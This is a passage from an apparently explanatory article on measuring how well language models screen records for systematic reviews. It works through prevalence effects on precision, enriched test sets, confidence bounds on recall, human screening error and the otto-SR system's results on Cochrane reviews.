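| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 75.6% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 6.8% | 0.813 | 0.125 |
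| Llama 3 70B | 87.1% | 84.1% | 67.5% | 77.6% | 57.8% | 0.8% | 0.695 | 0.017 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9% | 82.3% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 9.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |

Three researchers also screened the 800 records. They found between 72% and 77.5% of the relevant ones with a precision of about 90%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than all three on both measures.

Both sets contained the same 271 relevant records, and each model screened them with the same prompt, so the second run could show little more than random variation in recall. Recall hardly changed, though the paper presents this as a sign that the models stay sensitive on real corpora. The researchers had also used these records to choose the prompts, so the recall figures may be slightly too high for a new review. The full run is much more informative about specificity, because nearly all of its irrelevant records had not been tested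 before.

### How prevalence enters into precision

If π is the prevalence, the relevant records that a screener keeps make up a share of recall × π of the corpus, and the irrelevant ones a share of (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). This gives

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The table applies the formula to a screener with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 90%, working through 10,000 records.

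| Prevalence | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records kept | Precision | F1 | Share of corpus kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 90% | 0.93 | 53% |
| 10% | 950 | 900 | 51% | 0.67 | 19% |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 9% | 0.16 | 11% |
| 0.23%, as in the full Cochrane set | 22 | 998 | 2% | 0.04 | 10% |

The screener has the same error rates in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer relevant records to find and more irrelevant ones to keep by mistake.

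The formula is easier to use with odds:

kept relevant : kept irrelevant = [recall / (1 − specificity)] × (relevant : irrelevant in the corpus)

The small Cochrane set had about one relevant record for every two irrelevant ones, and the full set had one for every 441. To reach a precision of 50% on the full set, a screener would need a recall 441 times its false positive rate. With a recall of 95%, that means a specificity of 99.8%. Sanghera and colleagues calculate from the numbers reported in the reviews that even the Cochrane authors fell short of this, with a specificity of 99.3% and a precision of 23.5%.

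Hida and colleagues found no evidence that telling the model how rare relevant records are improves screening. When they added the true share of relevant records to prompts that each contained one record, Llama 3.3 changed between 0.9% and 2.3% of its decisions, depending on the review, and GPT-5 mini changed between 0.5% and 6.3%. A team starting a new review would also have to guess this share.

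### F1 scores from enriched test sets

An enriched test set contains a larger share of relevant records than the corpus it came from. Researchers build such sets because a random sample can contain too few relevant records to measure recall. For example, a random sample of 800 records from the full Cochrane set would contain about two relevant ones. But precision and F1 measured on an enriched set apply only to that set.

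The Cochrane authors' F1 of 0.381 on the full corpus can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.80 to 0.83 scored by the three researchers who screened the 800 records, because the share of relevant records was so different. The small open model that did best in the electronic-voting test had an F1 of 0.826 on 190 records, 36% of them relevant. If only 1% had been relevant and the model had kept the same share of irrelevant records, its precision would have been 4% and its F1 0.08.

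Enrichment can also change which model ranks first. On the 800 records, GPT-4o had a higher F1 than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.862 vs. 0.813). On the full set, Gemini had the higher F1 (0.125 vs. 0.074), even though it missed 66 relevant records and GPT-4o missed only 26. When relevant records are rare, F1 depends mostly on the number of false positives, so stricter models tend to score higher even if they miss more studies.

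If a paper reports recall and specificity, a team can estimate precision at its own prevalence, but the estimate is rough because specificity changes too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's specificity on the small set implies a precision of 5% on the full set, but the actual figure was nearly twice that. The sampling probably explains much of the difference. The researchers took 23 irrelevant records from every review, whatever its size, so each stood for about 880 records in the stroke review but fewer than eight in a review of blue-light filtering glasses. Broad searches return many records that are obviously off the subject, and the small set contained too few of them. Weighting each irrelevant record by the number it stands for would correct this without more screening.

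### Low precision and a small reading load

GPT-4o greatly reduced the reading despite its low precision of 3.8%, or about one relevant record in every 26 it kept. It kept only about 6,300 of the 119,695 records. At two abstracts a minute, one person could read those in about 53 hours, whereas the whole corpus would take about 1,000.

When relevant records are rare, the saving depends almost entirely on specificity, because the share of the corpus that people still have to read is close to 1 − specificity. Unlike precision, which compares the kept records with the few relevant ones, the saving compares them with the whole corpus.

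However, the 53 hours cover only abstracts. If all 6,300 records went straight to full-text reading, people would have to obtain and read more than five times as many papers as they would at the Cochrane authors' precision. It would be more sensible for a person to reread the abstracts first and discard the obvious mistakes.

Sanghera and colleagues also combined the models in pairs, either under the union rule or under a stricter rule that keeps a record only if both models do. The record counts below are calculated from the published recall and specificity.

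| Pair | Rule | Relevant records found | Records kept | Precision | Workload saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | either | 271 of 271 | 69,700 | 0.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | either | 258 | 28,600 | 0.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | either | 254 | 6,800 | 3.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | 214 | 1,900 | 11.2% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both | 187 | 1,300 | 14.5% | 99.1% |

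The paper highlights the pairs with perfect recall, the best of which saved 41.8% of the work. But all four such pairs on the full set include GPT-3.5, which had perfect recall and saved practically the same amount on its own. Under the union rule, adding a partner to a screener with perfect recall can only add false positives. The same applies to the small set, where 66 pairs had perfect recall and the best had a precision of 45.8%, equal to that of GPT-3.5 alone.

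GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the more useful pair. It found nine more relevant records than GPT-4o alone and kept about 450 more records in total, or 50 for each additional relevant one. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3 instead would find another four relevant records but keep more than 5,000 extra records for each one.

Screening software can save a lot of work and still miss many relevant records. *AIScreenR in herpes zoster HTA* used 11,445 references to test software that sends records to OpenAI's models. The software cut the workload by nearly 90% but missed 48 relevant references, for a recall of 61%. That report proposes a recall of at least 75% before full use, which would still be well below what a single human reader typically achieves.

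### Why recall differs so much

Recall on the full set ranged from 75.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 100% for GPT-3.5. Part of this spread comes from differences in the prompts. GPT-4o used the prompt that most strongly favoured inclusion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 used one that did not favour inclusion. Different prompts could have changed the order of the models.

These figures combine all 23 reviews, but recall varied between them, partly because some had few relevant records. Nine had five or fewer, so in most of these a single miss lowers recall by 20 to 50 percentage points. The combined figure is a poor guide to recall in such reviews, because six larger ones supplied more than half of the relevant records.

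Some reviews are also harder to screen than others. The models tended to miss more in the reviews where the three researchers missed more, although the researchers' results explained only about 20% of the variation in the models' results. Sanghera and colleagues suggest that the published criteria were sometimes unclear. A model has only those criteria and the abstract, whereas the original authors knew what they meant by the criteria and had read the full texts.

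Sanghera and colleagues write that language models exceeded the recall of human screeners, which they put at 87% for one screener and 97% for two. GPT-4o exceeded the single-screener figure on the full set, but only GPT-3.5 exceeded 97%, and it kept 58% of the corpus.

### Reviews that the models may have read

The Cochrane reviews appeared in August 2023, and several of the model versions date from 2024. The reviews, including their lists of included studies, could therefore have been in the models' training data. About half of the reviews appear from their version numbers to be updates, so some of these lists had been public for much longer. Sanghera and colleagues neither guard against this possibility nor discuss it.

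A model trained on a review may have memorized that a certain trial belongs to it and keep the record even if the abstract is vague, which would raise recall. Cochrane reviews also list studies excluded after full-text reading, and memorizing those would raise specificity. Neither would help with a new review, because its lists don't exist yet. The models can't have memorized everything, since four of the five missed between 26 and 66 relevant records on the full set. But memorizing 14 relevant records that a model would otherwise have missed would add five percentage points to its recall.

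Using newer reviews avoids the problem. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, used four reviews published after the models' training data ended. Mean recall was 83.6% and precision 18.5%. These figures don't show how much memory helped in the Cochrane test, because the models, prompts and reviews were different. The updated Cochrane reviews could provide a more direct comparison. If memory helps, a model should more reliably find studies already listed in an earlier version than equally clear studies added in the update.

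### Low prevalence in 2026

In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) tested three models on five reviews in which the share of relevant records varied widely. For each review, they refined the prompt on five records, aiming for perfect recall, then removed those records from the test. The results below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with specificity calculated from the published counts.

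| Subject of the review | Relevant records | Prevalence | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Workload saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh to prevent hernias | 18 of 3,937 | 0.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 15.4% | 97.0% |
| Antivirals after kidney transplants | 21 of 3,055 | 0.7% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 6.1% | 89.7% |
| Statin doses | 30 of 2,890 | 1.0% | 100% | 96.3% | 22.2% | 95.3% |
| Preventing fractures | 44 of 572 | 7.7% | 100% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 77.1% |
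| Costs of heart-failure drugs | 68 of 365 | 18.6% | 100% | 80.1% | 53.5% | 65.2% |

Precision was highest in the heart-failure review, where the model saved the least work. Specificity was also lower in the two reviews with the most relevant records, probably because they had fewer obvious exclusions. The lower specificity partly offset the effect of higher prevalence on precision. If specificity in the hernia review had been as low as in the heart-failure review, its precision would have been about 2% instead of 15%.

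Gemini also did well on reviews it is unlikely to have seen. It found all 142 relevant records in the fracture and statin reviews, which were still in progress, and the heart-failure review, which is dated 2026. In the two published reviews it found 37 of 39. Gemini therefore doesn't need to remember a review to achieve high recall. Small numbers still make some of the recall estimates imprecise. For the hernia review, Looareesuwan and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 77%.

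*Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026), from the Norwegian Institute for Water Research, had even fewer relevant records, with eight in a random sample of 500 from a review of urban green space and mental health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large found all eight, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found seven, and DeepSeek V3 found three. One record changes recall by 12.5 percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank the first four models on recall. The researchers also refined the prompt using the models' answers on the same 500 records. Although DeepSeek missed five of the eight relevant records, it had the highest accuracy and F1 of the five models because it kept only ten irrelevant records, compared with 70 for Gemini.

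### Screening 200,000 records

In August 2026, Dobin, Witmer and colleagues posted a medRxiv preprint on an agent called ScreenAgent, which Yesil Science's *AI screens 200,000 medical papers for pennies* (2026) reported on the same month. They were looking for links between economic policy and suicide prevention, and the relevant studies are scattered across several fields. ScreenAgent screened 201,064 records for $855.91, or 0.43 cents per record, and reduced the workload by 99.4%. If that percentage applies to the whole corpus, people had about 1,200 records left to read.

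Its recall was 97.7%, or 43 of 44 eligible studies. On two published reviews it was 95.9% and 97.4%. These are good results, but the 44 studies came from an internal validation set, so 97.7% is an estimate for the full corpus. With one miss in 44, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to more than 99%.

Checking a random sample of exclusions doesn't help much at this scale. If a screener has excluded 200,000 records and ten of them are eligible, a random sample of 500 would most likely contain none of the ten. People would have to read about 52,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Negative predictive value, the share of exclusions that are correct, is no better as a safeguard. It rounds to 100% for GPT-4o on the full Cochrane set, even though GPT-4o missed nearly one in ten relevant records.

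It is more efficient to give only doubtful records a second look. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) proposes that a cheap model screen every record and rate its confidence, and that a stronger model re-examine the low-confidence ones. ScreenAgent also uses a second model, run with more effort, to check the results, and people make the final decisions. Cost is becoming a weaker reason for such designs, because GPT-5.6 Sol could screen all 201,064 records for about $820 at the price Li and colleagues estimated.

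But a second model can't recover information missing from the abstract. In *Every record or rank and stop* (2026), presented at a health-economics conference in November, a language model decided on every record for 38 topics. The model found 191 of 202 relevant records (94.6% recall), and the abstracts of the 11 it missed lacked the term that determined their eligibility. To find such studies, a team has to keep records with incomplete abstracts and check the full text.

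## A living review screened by GPT-4o: which human decision counts as correct

Human reviewers can judge a record twice, first from its abstract and then from the full text. Researchers can score a language model against either decision, and the choice can change recall a great deal. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o found 100% of the studies in the final version of a review on depression. In one update of that review, it found only 58% of the records that people had selected for full-text reading. The 100% figure matters more for the review's conclusions, but it is based on few studies.

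### Two labels for the same record

Ava Homiar, James Thomas and colleagues published this test in 2025. They used records from a living systematic review, which is updated as new studies appear. Its topic is whether drugs that increase dopamine activity help people with depression who have lost the ability to feel pleasure, a symptom called anhedonia. Ostinelli, Salanti and colleagues describe the review in *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression* (2025). Pairs of reviewers screened the abstracts independently, and the team then read 528 reports in full and included 63 trials.

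For each record, GPT-4o answered eight yes/no questions about possible reasons to exclude it, such as whether the study lacked a placebo or comparison group. Homiar and colleagues developed these questions on 1,045 records, then tested them on the other 11,939 records from the original search and on two later updates. Records without an abstract would have gone straight to people, so the recall figures don't cover them.

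| | Original search | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 11,939 | 167 | 334 |
| Records without an abstract | 1,151 | 7 | 9 |
| Passed by people at title and abstract | 290 | 1 | 12 |
| Of these, kept by GPT-4o | 265 (91%) | 1 (100%) | 7 (58%) |
| Included after full-text reading | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Of these, kept by GPT-4o | 60 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| Left for people to screen | 3,004 | 35 | 48 |

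GPT-4o excluded 30 records that people had initially kept, 25 in the original search and 5 in the second update. People later rejected all 30 after reading the full texts. The exclusions are misses if the first human decision counts as correct, but if the final list does, they are correct and would have saved people the reading.

The lower figure measures how closely the model reproduces the human first screening, and the higher one measures whether the review would have lost a study. A team deciding whether to use the model mainly needs the higher figure, because the review's conclusions depend only on the included studies.

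The lower figure is still a useful warning, because people often pass a record when the abstract leaves them in doubt, and a model that drops such records may be guessing. In the original search, GPT-4o's perfect score probably reflects something it found in the abstracts rather than luck. Of the 290 records that people passed, 60 were eligible, so a model that dropped 25 of the 290 at random would have only about a 0.2% chance of losing no eligible study. In the second update, the same calculation gives a 32% chance, so luck could easily explain why none of the five dropped records was eligible.

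The final list is also an incomplete record of what was eligible. Reviewers read only the full texts of records they had passed at screening, as in the gaze review, and they can make mistakes at both stages.

Recall also gives every included study equal weight, but only 6 of the 63 trials reported data on anhedonia, the review's main outcome. A screener that missed 3 of the 63 trials at random would still have 95% recall, but would have about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one of those six.

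### Doubtful records lower precision

The choice of label can affect precision even more than recall. Sciurti and colleagues scored their compact models against both human decisions in all three of their reviews. These are the results for GPT-4o mini with a cut-off of 50. "First pass" means that every record that passed title and abstract screening counts as relevant, and "final" means that only included studies do.

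| Subject of the review | Records passed | Studies included | Recall, first pass | Recall, final | Precision, first pass | Precision, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine literacy | 64 | 18 | 93.8% | 100% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Resistant hospital bacterium | 322 | 25 | 74.5% | 96.0% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Vitamins and COVID-19 | 72 | 37 | 87.5% | 97.3% | 10.2% | 5.8% |

In the bacterium review, the model missed 82 of the 322 records that people had passed, but only 1 of the 25 included studies. Switching to the final label therefore raises recall by more than 21 percentage points. It also cuts precision to a tenth, because the model kept the same records but far fewer of them now count as relevant:

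final precision = first-pass precision × (included studies kept / passed records kept)

For the bacterium review, this is 10.7% × 24/240, or about 1.1%.

In the bacterium review, people passed 322 records at the first screening and included 25 in the end, so their first screening had a precision of 7.8% by the final label. A model that copied their first decisions perfectly would have a precision of 100% by the first-screening label and 7.8% by the final label. Precision and F1 scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same label. In the second update of the living review, the published precision is 20% against the first pass and 4% against the final list. The counts suggest a slightly smaller drop, from 18% to 5%.

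Using the final label raises recall only if a model's misses are mostly records that people go on to reject. On the vaccine review, Gemma 2 9B, another of the compact models, missed four records that people had passed. Two of these were among the 18 included studies, so its recall fell from 93.8% to 88.9%. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) compared four models on five questions from Japanese sepsis treatment guidelines. People had passed 252 records and included 41. GPT-4o's recall was 75% by the first label and 85% by the final label, but for the other three models the two figures differed by only one percentage point.

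If a paper gives the counts for both stages, readers can calculate either set of scores. Reporting both would improve on common practice, since Madeyski and colleagues found that only 7 of the 29 papers they examined gave complete counts for even one label.

### How much a perfect score proves

Small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall, as Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. If a model finds each eligible study independently with probability r, it has probability rⁿ of finding all n studies. A model that misses one study in ten on average therefore has a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 studies.

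The one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5%:

rⁿ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

| Included studies, all found | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 1 (first update) | 5% |
| 2 (second update) | 22% |
| 3 (both updates) | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 60 (original search) | 95.1% |
| 63 (original search and updates) | 95.4% |
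| 299 | 99.0% |

A screener has to find 59 out of 59 included studies to show that its recall is above 95%. The living review's original search, with 60 included studies, is only just large enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a quick estimate, the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has a certain side effect. If the trial has more than 30 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, where n is the number of patients. By the same rule, a screener that misses none of 60 included studies could still have a miss rate of up to 5%.

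Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, calculate confidence bounds on recall for screening large document collections, including those in legal cases. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, a team needs a sample of 14 relevant documents if the screening missed none of them, 22 if it missed one and 30 if it missed two.

GPT-4o's perfect score could also have been slightly lower in another run. Homiar and colleagues ran 73 included records through the prompts ten times each, and the model wrongly excluded a record in one of the 730 decisions. In the run with that error, its recall on these records was 72 out of 73, or 98.6%.

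The bound assumes that the studies are independent tests. Two records of the same trial are not independent, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the other. The bound also applies only to studies like the 60 tested, which all come from one review with one set of criteria, so they show little about how well GPT-4o would screen for a review on a different subject.

Sciurti and colleagues have somewhat broader evidence. With a cut-off of 50, a majority vote of their three models found all 80 included studies in the three reviews and saved 66% to 91% of the screening. Treating the 80 studies as one sample gives a lower bound of 96.3% on recall. But three reviews are too few to show how much recall varies between subjects.

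Published recall can also be lower than the actual result. In the sepsis test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found all 41 included studies, but Oami and colleagues report a recall of 94% for both. A standard correction used in combining the five questions lowered the figure. For each question where a model missed nothing, the correction adds half a hit and half a miss, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The exact lower bound on recall for 41 out of 41 is 93%.

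### Separate records for tuning and testing

These bounds are valid only if the researchers did not use the same studies to write the prompt. Homiar and colleagues took 1,045 development records from the original search and removed them from the test set. They drew 45 records first, then batches of 200. They put 50 relevant records into the first batch of 200 because a random batch would have contained few. They revised the prompts on 50 records at a time until GPT-4o found every relevant one or further changes stopped helping. This took an estimated 30 to 40 hours over three months.

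The revisions show why a separate test was necessary. The final prompt names two older antidepressants, phenelzine and imipramine, as examples of drugs that qualify, presumably because the model had rejected records about them. Adding the names helps with those records, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise an unlisted drug. Development records are still useful for catching plain mistakes. As printed in the paper, an intermediate prompt told the model to label a study "not_rct" if it was a randomised controlled trial, the design the review was meant to include. The final version corrects this.

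Trying many prompts also makes a perfect score likely by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 20 relevant records, and each prompt has a true recall of 90%. If the prompts miss records independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one will find all 20. The team would choose that prompt, but its recall on new records would still be 90%.

Lewis and colleagues describe the same bias in teams that estimate their recall from a sample after every batch of documents and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. In their simplest example, with a 50% target and a sample of ten relevant documents, the team would stop at a true recall of about 45% on average.

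Recall also depends on which score a team tunes its prompts for. Adam and colleagues tried 515 prompts, and the ones with the best F1 had a recall of 72.2%, below the average of 83.6% across all their tests. Homiar and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring perfect recall during development.

The 11,939 test records could reveal whether the prompt worked only on the development records. But both sets came from the same search, so the test could not show how well the prompt would work on later research. The updates are closer to real use, because a team would write the prompt once and apply it to new records as they arrive. New studies may use different terms, and the review's focus may shift.

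GPT-4o excluded 79% of the records in the first update and 86% in the second, so it did not become much less selective on newer records. In an informal comparison, a conventional classifier trained on more than 1,000 labelled records saved only 40% of the work on the updates. GPT-4o is also unlikely to have succeeded by memorizing the final list of included studies, because the model came out in May 2024 and the full review appeared in October 2025.

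The updates add very little evidence about recall because they contained only three included studies. At that rate, it would take about 40 updates without a miss to show from the updates alone that recall is above 95%. Until then, people would have to keep screening every record to detect any misses.

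## otto-SR against human reviewers on Cochrane reviews

GPT-4o's recall in the living review depended on which human decision counted as correct, but both calculations assumed that the people had made no mistakes. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They ran their system, otto-SR, on a whole issue of Cochrane reviews and had two people check every discrepancy. The twelve reviews included 64 eligible studies, and otto-SR found 114. In a separate test, otto-SR missed far fewer studies than a group of graduate-level researchers.

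Both results favour the system, but neither is a simple measure of human error. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original reviews, and the researchers' recall was lower than that of pairs of readers in a dedicated trial.

### Two rounds of screening by GPT-4.1

A user gives otto-SR a file of citations from a database search. GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts, which Gemini 2.0 Flash converts from PDFs into structured text. Then o3-mini-high extracts the results of the included studies. The project's summary page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes this process. All three models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

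Cao and colleagues tested screening on 32,357 citations from five reviews. They treated the original authors' decisions after reading the full texts as the correct answers. otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the graduate-level researchers.

For every 100 included studies, otto-SR missed about 3 and the researchers missed about 18. Its lower specificity would add at most about 65 false positives across the 32,357 citations. If 1% of the citations were relevant, precision would be about 32% for otto-SR and 30% for the researchers.

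Sanghera and colleagues argue that comparing a model with people who repeat the screening is more useful than comparing it with the original reviewers. The original reviewers' recall is not very informative, because it is measured against a list of their own decisions. People who repeat the screening have only the written criteria, as the model does. But they also score lower whenever they read an ambiguous criterion differently from the original reviewers, even if their reading is just as sensible.

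Five other reviews could also have given a quite different human average. In an earlier study by Cao's group, experienced reviewers' recall averaged 75.1% and ranged from 44.1% to 100%.

### How many studies people miss

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues measured human error in a randomised trial published in 2020. Its 280 participants screened 2,000 abstracts, and the researchers compared their decisions with those of two systematic reviews. A single reader found 86.6% of the relevant abstracts (95% CI 80.6% to 91.2%), and two readers found 97.5% (95% CI 95.1% to 98.8%).

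One reader missed 13.4% and a pair missed 2.5%, so the second reader caught about four fifths of what one reader would have missed. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, and one vote had been enough to keep a record, a pair would have missed 1.8% (13.4% × 13.4%). The actual figure was slightly higher, so people share some mistakes, but not many.

| Screener | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
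| One reader, 2020 trial | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Two readers, 2020 trial | 97.5% | – |
| Graduate-level researchers, otto-SR test | 81.7% | 98.1% |
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The first version of the otto-SR abstract describes the human comparison as a traditional workflow with two reviewers, which makes its recall of 81.7% look surprisingly low beside the trial's 97.5%. One reason may be that single readers in the trial kept about 20% of the irrelevant abstracts, while the researchers in the otto-SR test kept only about 2% of the irrelevant records. People who keep more doubtful records usually miss fewer relevant ones. A team that reads abstracts and then full texts can also lose a study at either stage, so a recall of 90% at each stage gives 81% overall.

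otto-SR was clearly better than the researchers at nearly the same specificity. But the test does not show that a careful review team would miss 18% of the studies, and on recall alone, the pairs in the trial did about as well as otto-SR.

Other studies support the value of a second reader. Stoll, Izadi and colleagues found that adding one raised the number of included articles by 6.6% to 9.1%. Readers can still disagree substantially about which records to keep, even when their agreement looks high. Hanegraaf, Wondimu and colleagues examined 45 reviews and found an average kappa of 0.82 for abstract screening. Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two readers each keep 50 of 1,000 records. A kappa of 0.82 then means that they agree on 983 of the 1,000, but both keep only about 41 of the 59 or so records that at least one of them keeps.

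A claim that a model makes fewer errors than a person also depends on which errors count. *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Joos, Keim and Fischer, 2025) reports lower error rates than single human annotators. The study tested models on 8,323 computer-science papers with validated human labels. Three models from 2024, combined under the union rule, found 87 of the 88 relevant papers and kept 167 irrelevant ones, so 2.0% of their decisions were wrong. An error rate has the same weakness as accuracy, since excluding every paper would have lowered it to 1.1%. Missing only one relevant paper is much better evidence for the method than the low error rate.

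### Fifty more studies in twelve reviews

In the Cochrane test, otto-SR screened 146,276 citations for twelve reviews and reproduced and updated the main analysis of each. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. For twelve reviews, statistics software usually gives an upper quartile of 0.25 when nine have no misses and the tenth has one, so otto-SR missed studies in at least three reviews. The quartiles don't show how many it missed in the two worst cases.

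The total of 114 eligible studies is 50 (78%) more than the original authors found. In the first version of the abstract, otto-SR's developers wrote that the original authors had "likely missed" a median of 2 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 1 to 6.5. These figures imply at least 39 missed studies in total, with at least 24 of them from three reviews. Most of the gain may therefore reflect problems with a few reviews, such as a narrow search or an unclear criterion.

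A published review may lack a study because the study appeared after the authors' search, the search failed to retrieve it, the authors overlooked it while screening, or they deliberately excluded it because they understood the criteria differently. Only an oversight during screening is a screening error. The ratio of 64 to 114 (56%) therefore doesn't measure the Cochrane authors' recall, especially as otto-SR was also updating the reviews.

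Still, independent research has found such errors in published reviews. Ford, Guyatt and colleagues repeated the article screening for eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had together missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones. Hamilton, Mckenzie and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* that several studies have challenged the idea that systematic reviews are inherently replicable.

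The speed of otto-SR is harder to compare with human work. In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao reports that otto-SR did the equivalent of about 12 work-years of human work in two days. But the original authors also had to define the questions, develop the searches and write the reviews, and people still had to check the discrepancies after otto-SR had finished.

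### When a missed study changes the result

With the new data, the pooled effect became statistically significant in two of the twelve reviews and lost its significance in one. An effect is usually called significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each study gets a weight equal to 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more. A newly found study then changes the pooled effect by

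change = (new study's share of the total weight) × (new study's effect − old pooled effect)

A missed study therefore has little influence if it is small or agrees with the others. But adding even a study that agrees perfectly narrows the confidence interval, which alone can make a result significant.

The table shows invented trials of a treatment that might shorten hospital stays. Each trial has a standard error of one day, and negative numbers mean a shorter stay.

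| Trials already included | Pooled effect in days (95% interval) | Effect in the missed trial | Pooled effect after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.90 (−1.88 to 0.08) | −0.90 | −0.90 (−1.78 to −0.02) |
| 4 | −1.00 (−1.98 to −0.02) | 0 | −0.80 (−1.68 to 0.08) |
| 20 | −0.90 (−1.34 to −0.46) | 0 | −0.86 (−1.28 to −0.43) |

In the first row, the missed trial makes the result significant without changing the estimate. In the second, the result is no longer significant, although the estimate changes by only a fifth of a day. With 20 trials already included, the same contradictory trial makes almost no difference.

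The Cochrane reviews averaged about five studies each, so one more study of typical size would have carried about a sixth of the weight, enough to change whether a borderline result was significant. Yet statistical significance did not change in nine of the twelve reviews, even though the total number of studies nearly doubled. This is probably partly because the additional studies were concentrated in a few reviews.

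A change in significance is also a crude measure. If the end of a confidence interval moves from 0.08 to −0.02 days, it crosses zero and significance can change, but the difference would not matter to a patient. A large change in the estimated benefit could matter a great deal without affecting significance. The size of the change in each pooled effect would be more informative.

The cause of the changes is also uncertain. Cao and colleagues used both the studies otto-SR selected and the data it extracted, and two people verified both. A result could therefore have changed because of an added study or because of a corrected number from an old one. Adding only the new studies to the original reviews' data would isolate the effect of the missed studies.

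Which studies a screener misses also matters. If the studies are of equal size and the misses are random, a recall of 81.7% makes the average confidence interval about 11% wider, and a recall of 96.7% makes it less than 2% wider. Neither would bias the estimate. But if a screener tends to miss trials that found no effect, perhaps because their abstracts describe the outcome only vaguely, the pooled effect will be too large. Adding more trials doesn't correct this if the screener keeps missing the ones that found no effect.

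### Scores against an incomplete list

If the published list omits an eligible study, a screener that includes the study gets a false positive, and one that excludes it gets credit for a correct exclusion.

Suppose 100 studies are eligible for a review. The human reviewers included 80 of them, missed the other 20, and included 5 ineligible studies by mistake. Two screeners, one independent of the reviewers and one like-minded, each keep 76 of the 80 eligible studies that the reviewers included, one of the 5 included by mistake, and 20 other ineligible studies. They differ only on the 20 eligible studies that the reviewers missed. The independent screener finds 19 of these, while the like-minded one misses all 20, as the reviewers did.

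| | Independent screener | Like-minded screener |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the published list | 91% | 91% |
| True recall | 95% | 76% |
| Precision against the published list | 66% | 79% |
| True precision | 82% | 78% |
| F1 against the published list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| True F1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Against the published list, the two screeners have the same recall and the like-minded one has the higher F1, even though it misses 24 eligible studies and the independent one misses 5. Its F1 is higher because its decisions are closer to those of the review authors. A model whose training data included the published review could score higher for the same reason, since it may reproduce the authors' mistakes along with their correct decisions.

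In the Cochrane test, a perfect screener that kept exactly the 114 eligible studies would have a precision of only 56% against the original list of 64, assuming that all 64 are among the 114. The scores from the five-review test have the same weakness, because the original authors' decisions served as the correct answers. Some of the apparent false positives, both otto-SR's and the researchers', may be eligible studies.

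### Asking experts to judge again

The obvious remedy is to have experts judge the disputed studies again. Cao and colleagues did something similar in their tests of data extraction and of risk of bias, which is how far flaws in a study's design could distort its results. They established the correct answers through blinded adjudication of the original reviews' data and assessments, in which the assessors didn't know who had given which answer and so couldn't favour one side. On 4,495 data points, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%. These comparisons have a firmer basis than the one for screening, which treated the review authors' decisions as correct.

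Checking only the disagreements can still overstate a screener's recall. Suppose faultless experts examine every study on which a screener in the example differs from the published list. They would put the independent screener's recall at 96%, close to its true 95%. But they would put the like-minded screener's at 95%, although it found only 76% of the eligible studies, because they would never see the 20 eligible studies that both it and the published list missed.

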